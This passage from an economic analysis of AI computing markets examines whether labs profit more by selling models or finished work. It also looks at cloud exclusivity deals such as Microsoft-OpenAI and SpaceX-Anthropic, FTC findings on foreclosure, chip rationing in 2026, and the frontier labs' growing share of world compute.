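Sharing can also destroy value. Abramovitch gives the example of financial trading, which earns about $200 billion a year. A firm makes a lot of money if it can predict a price better than anyone else, but if ten firms can make the same prediction, they compete the profit away, just as nine software firms in the earlier example made far less profit than one. An AI company might therefore earn less by selling its best model to every trading firm than by trading for itself.

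The most profitable use of computing capacity might be research rather than a product. Patel expects labs to give research a growing share of their chips, because a better model raises what all their chips will earn later. He asks why Anthropic would sell computing to a trading firm for $100 million a megawatt if it could make more by using the same chips internally.

The single monopoly profit argument is a good reply to much of this. A company with a unique AI could charge customers almost everything the AI is worth to them and leave them to run the trading desks and law firms. Owners of shopping centres mostly rent their space to shops for the same reason, since running a shop takes different skills from owning a building.

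The reply works only if the company can charge a hedge fund far more than a school for the same model, and charge for results it can't easily observe. Narayanan and Kapur explain how even a simple fee for each customer complaint resolved could go badly. Customers would combine several complaints into one, and the AI company would be tempted to close complaints without solving them. A company that did the work itself would avoid this problem, but would have to take on everything else the business requires, such as licences, sales staff and legal liability.

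Another objection is that no company may stay far enough ahead. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies with similar models at the frontier, and they think a sudden lead that nobody can close is highly implausible. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* predicts five to seven leading labs and argues that a lab's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. A lab far ahead should sell its model at a high price. Evenly matched labs should sell products built on their models. A lab slightly ahead might keep its newest model private for a while to build products that its competitors can't. It would lose much of its revenue from selling model access, and Altman has publicly rejected the idea.

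The claim also assumes that one company owns both the AI and the chips, which is often untrue. If an hour of AI work sells for $30 and a chip-hour costs $3 to supply, who gets the other $27 depends on what is scarce.

| | Chips are plentiful | Chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| One company has the capable AI | That company | That company and the chip owners, who bargain over it |
| Many companies have it | Users, because the price falls towards $3 | Chip owners, because rents rise towards $30 |

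If many companies have equally good AI and chips are scarce, a chip owner can collect the gain as rent without entering its customers' markets. Selling finished work is most attractive to a chip owner that also has the best AI, such as Google if its models pulled clearly ahead. Even then the $30 wouldn't last, because a huge increase in the supply of AI work would lower its price.

Narayanan and Kapur think that labs will move towards selling finished work anyway, because they have no lasting lead. If prices for access to models fall close to cost, labs will need another source of profit, so they expect labs to sell products and eventually "digital workers". The potential market is everything that companies spend on labour, which is far more than they spend on software. An AI agent that works in every team of a company learns how the company works, and replacing it would mean losing that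 knowledge. On this view, customers become dependent on the agent even if several other companies have models just as good. Microsoft and Google start with an advantage, because much of the world's office work already happens in their software.

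## What large owners of computing capacity have done

Several owners now rent capacity to companies they compete with, so their conduct is a rough test of foreclosure theory. Much of the evidence comes from company statements and press reports because most contracts are private.

### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to OpenAI (2019). OpenAI had to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft could still rent capacity to anyone. Such a deal can weaken rival clouds by keeping a large customer away from them.

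OpenAI took a long time to move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found a change labelled "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code from December 2020, 17 months after the two companies' deal. Their 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, puts Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion by late 2024. The companies have since renegotiated the terms three times.

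| Date | Who may supply OpenAI's new capacity | Where OpenAI may sell access to its models |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2025 | Microsoft | Azure |
| January 2025 | Microsoft first, then others | Azure |
| October 2025 | Anyone | Azure, except for US national security customers |
| April 2026 | Anyone | Any cloud, but usually Azure first |

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). It also allowed OpenAI to build some of its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others, according to GeekWire. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI invested in Stargate and Microsoft did not.

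In the October deal, Microsoft (2025) supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and gave up its right of first refusal. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so the new commitment equals about five years of spending at that rate.

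Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

A chip shortage can explain why Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity. Suppose an extra chip-hour would bring OpenAI $10 of revenue and cost it $6, and OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of revenue. If Microsoft has no chip to spare and enforces its exclusivity, neither company earns anything from that hour. If OpenAI rents the chip from Oracle, Microsoft gets $2.54, made up of its $2 revenue share and its 27 percent stake in the $2 OpenAI has left. Microsoft gains from enforcing exclusivity only when it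 has idle chips that OpenAI would otherwise not rent.

Microsoft may also have loosened the terms partly to satisfy competition authorities, who were examining the partnership. It gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board that same month. OpenAI had also become large enough to bargain hard. The case shows that exclusivity over a big customer can erode within a few years, but it is unclear which pressure caused the change.

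It is also unclear how much exclusivity held OpenAI back. Its capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, while Microsoft was still its exclusive provider. It tripled again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, under the looser terms. But OpenAI added only 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025, and Microsoft might not have been able to supply the larger amount alone.

Microsoft entered OpenAI's market without restricting OpenAI's supply of computing capacity. It uses OpenAI's models in Copilot, an assistant that competes with ChatGPT. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models gives it much of what a merger would have, while OpenAI can still sell the models to everyone else.

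### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers and rivals

The FTC report also covers Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. The FTC noted when it released the report that both companies also develop their own AI models.

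FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for cloud providers' investments in partners that spend much of the money on the providers' own cloud services. This arrangement also limits the investor's potential losses. One provider reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

The staff reported that one cloud provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one contract barred the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

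The FTC removed names to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell which company did what. The evidence stops in September 2024. FTC staff warned that a cloud provider with shares in one AI developer might limit computing for that developer's competitors, but they did not find that any had done so. They also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Ferguson voted to publish the report, but his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected to its section on possible future effects, which he called speculation. He still urged the FTC to make sure that large technology firms don't control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the statement, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in its review *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considers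 it uncertain how much weight the report will carry under the Trump administration.

Anthropic's growth since then is hard to reconcile with foreclosure. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose from about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, most of it rented from Amazon and Google. Amazon would also hurt its own chip business by driving away the main user of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity, in which case Anthropic was using about 58 percent of all Trainium2 chips in existence.

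Google and Amazon also earn money when their cloud customers choose Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of its gross margin on those sales, which came to $360 million in 2025. For example, if a customer spends $10 on Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic might pay Google $4 for the computing, of which $1 is profit, plus half of the remaining $6. Google would make $4 in total. If the customer spent the $10 on Google's own Gemini instead, and the computing still cost Google $3, Google would make $7.

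If Google stopped offering Claude, it would gain on customers who switched to Gemini and lose on those who followed Claude to another cloud. It would gain overall only if more than four in seven (about 57 percent) switched to Gemini. Google's shares in Anthropic raise that threshold a little, because Google benefits from Claude's sales wherever they happen. Google could hardly count on so many customers switching, because Claude is among the strongest models.

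Anthropic has since spread its spending. CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute* lists Anthropic's commitments from confidential documents for its share offering, which put the total at $518 billion or more.

| Supplier | Commitment | Other relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Helps design Google's chips |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Investor and rival |
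| Amazon | $110 billion | Investor and rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Rival |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Rival and large shareholder in OpenAI |

Every supplier in the table except Broadcom sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. None accounts for more than about a third of the total, which protects Anthropic if one of them turns hostile. But if the Broadcom leases are for TPUs, as seems likely, 53 percent of the commitments are with Google or for chips that Google designed.

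### Who got chips in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and largest customers, and that well-funded startups were struggling to rent any. In 2023, Holmes and Gardizy's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* had described a similar situation, in which those three companies and Oracle were limiting customers' access to AI servers.

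The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarised the 2026 report. According to a Microsoft insider, Azure sorts its customers into three tiers. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders come first, then customers with their own sales representatives, then small firms that buy through resellers. Microsoft had begun asking customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. It told its staff that long waits would last until at least the end of 2026.

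Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models, was one of the small customers affected. It had rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each, when several clouds were competing for its business, according to Digital Today. When it wanted more, some sales representatives stopped answering, and others asked for much higher prices and a three-year contract. Krea eventually signed for one year at $3.70, 32 percent more than before. At that price, Microsoft's minimum order would cost about $32 million, or 39 percent of all the money Krea had raised.

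Lightning AI, a smaller cloud, had about 40,000 GPUs in operation and requests for about 400,000 from some 40 customers. Those requests probably overstate demand, because desperate customers ask several clouds for the same chips. If each customer had asked five clouds, true demand would be 80,000 GPUs.

Some startups and investors looked for alternatives to the cloud providers. The venture firm General Catalyst considered pooling GPUs for the companies it invests in. Collide, which builds AI agents for the oil and gas industry, planned to spend about $500,000 on its own chips, enough for about a dozen H100s at late-2026 prices.

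These accounts make the case for foreclosure look stronger than it is. Microsoft's tiers rank customers by how much they spend, not by whether they compete with Microsoft. The chips went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are a threat to Microsoft, rather than to an oil-industry startup that is not. CoreWeave, which isn't trying to protect models of its own, raised its prices and lengthened its contracts in the same months. Because firms with and without competing products behaved alike, scarcity is a simpler explanation than foreclosure.

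Microsoft also took GPU access away from pay-as-you-go customers who left their servers idle for as little as a few hours. An owner withholding chips to raise rents would have no reason to object to idle servers, so this rule is also evidence against that theory.

The keep-or-rent rule would justify cloud providers in favouring their own teams if those teams earned more per chip than a tenant would pay, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. The FTC quotes an internal document in which one cloud provider complained that a few large customers on steep discounts were using too many of its scarce GPUs and hoarding them, which suggests that clouds don't always give chips to whoever values them most.

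Even chip designers and labs were short of computing. Goldman (2026) reported that teams at Nvidia competed for GPUs, and that a researcher on its own Nemotron models had to argue that the models mattered to the company's future. Nvidia could have kept as many chips as it liked, so it presumably expected to earn more by selling them. Tunguz reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was dropping some projects because it didn't have enough compute.

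### SpaceX as landlord to its rivals

SpaceX owns xAI, which built two data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, to train its own Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. Three months earlier, Elon Musk had publicly called the bias he saw in Anthropic's chatbot "misanthropic and evil", but the rental income evidently outweighed his objection.

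SpaceX said in its share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), that it would train Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting "select compute capacity" to others. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

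SpaceX got a high price for chips that were already running. If the $15 billion a year paid only for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, the rate would be about $5.70 an hour for each. The actual rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but a one-year H100 contract cost only $2.35 an hour in March.

The companies expanded the deal several times. By November, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The monthly bill rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Thirty-seven months at that rate would total about $115 billion, so spending would reach $120.5 billion only if neither company ends the deal early.

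However, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one set of capacity and March 2027 for another. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would stop paying for the first set in about April and for the second in about June. Anthropic is therefore firmly committed to only about $15 billion to $22 billion from December onwards, or 13 to 18 percent of the headline figure, depending on how the capacity divides between the two sets.

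The notice clause helps whichever side has better alternatives at the time. In a shortage, SpaceX could threaten to take its chips back, and Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that takes years to build. When chips are plentiful, Anthropic can threaten to leave. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly plans to give up are a small part of the arrangement. At the $5 an hour per chip that SpaceX was asking from new tenants, they would rent for about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of Anthropic's full monthly bill. Sen reported that SpaceX, Anthropic and Nvidia did not immediately respond to questions about the end of that lease.

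Musk has said Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts, more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1. He has an interest in saying so. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX's AI division earned $7.56 billion that quarter, more than nine times as much as a year earlier.

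Google also rents extra capacity from SpaceX at a high price, about $920 million a month, even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else and rents many of them to Anthropic, a rival. Its contracts with Anthropic may have prevented it from keeping more of its own chips, or TPUs may not be close enough substitutes for Nvidia chips in the work it planned.

SpaceX's conduct closely fits the keep-or-rent rule. Musk reportedly told his engineers to put revenue per GPU ahead of scores on AI benchmarks. But SpaceX gave up little by renting to Anthropic, because its own models had fewer users to lose. An owner whose product competed closely with its tenant's would have more reason to refuse, so SpaceX's example is weak evidence of how that owner would behave.

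### How much computing capacity the labs use

Labs can also gain market power if they come to use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents. Each range should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

| Lab | Central estimate | Range | Who owned most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
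| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI has published how much power its data centres use, and a second method based on its cloud spending gives nearly the same result. Anthropic's estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly only 42 percent of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

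The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but many were not yet running. The five labs used 38 percent of operating capacity if 16 million were running, and 51 percent if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) favours the lower share.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, and their share is growing. If a group's share today is s, its capacity grows by a factor of a each year and the world's capacity grows by a factor of b, then after t years its share is:

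share = s × (a ÷ b)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, the two labs start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's capacity triples. Their share reaches 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If the labs' capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 each year instead of 4, their share would reach only 32 percent after five years.

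Once the labs use most of the world's chips, their computing capacity can't keep growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for the labs to keep growing at their current rate. Long before the labs reach that point, two of them could be renting most of the cloud companies' capacity. The cloud companies would then depend on the labs at least as much as the labs depend on them.

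### Labs that build for themselves

The labs are also taking on some of their suppliers' work. OpenAI is designing chips with Broadcom and has invested in Stargate. Anthropic now leases some chips directly, and other companies house them in data centres built for its use. It calls this arrangement Anthropic Direct. It signs separate contracts for the chips and the buildings, so it could change one without giving up the other.

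Leasing chips directly lets a lab avoid the cloud provider's margin, which in late 2026 was about $8 an hour on a B300 that was cheaply financed and rarely idle. But the lab then takes on the risk the provider used to carry. Anthropic's commitments had reached about $900.9 billion by 10 November, about 20 times the annualized revenue it was reportedly approaching in May. Anthropic can easily leave the SpaceX deal, but many of its other deals allow little cancellation.

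One of the FTC staff's concerns was that AI developers might accept a cloud provider's terms because they had few other sources of funding. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 weakens that concern. It raised about $81.3 billion, nearly eight times what Amazon and Google together had invested in the company by the time of the FTC report. Smaller labs still have to raise their first few billion dollars, however, and the largest clouds remain among the most likely investors.

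Labs also compete with the software firms that buy their models, most directly in coding tools. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, while independent tools such as Windsurf depend at least partly on models from the labs. If computing capacity ran short, a lab could supply its own tool before the independent ones.

The labs rationed their own users in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic tightened its session limits and offered extra use at quiet hours, and OpenAI began charging Codex business customers per token. Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas. These changes don't show whether the labs treated independent tools as well as their own customers. Comparing the speed and error rates of the same model inside a lab's own tool and through its paid access would test that directly.

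Access to the newest models is a clearer case of unequal treatment. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its latest model to about 40 organisations, and Tunguz gives both capacity and security as reasons. A security restriction can last long after the chip shortage ends, and it affects an excluded software firm in the same way as a capacity restriction.
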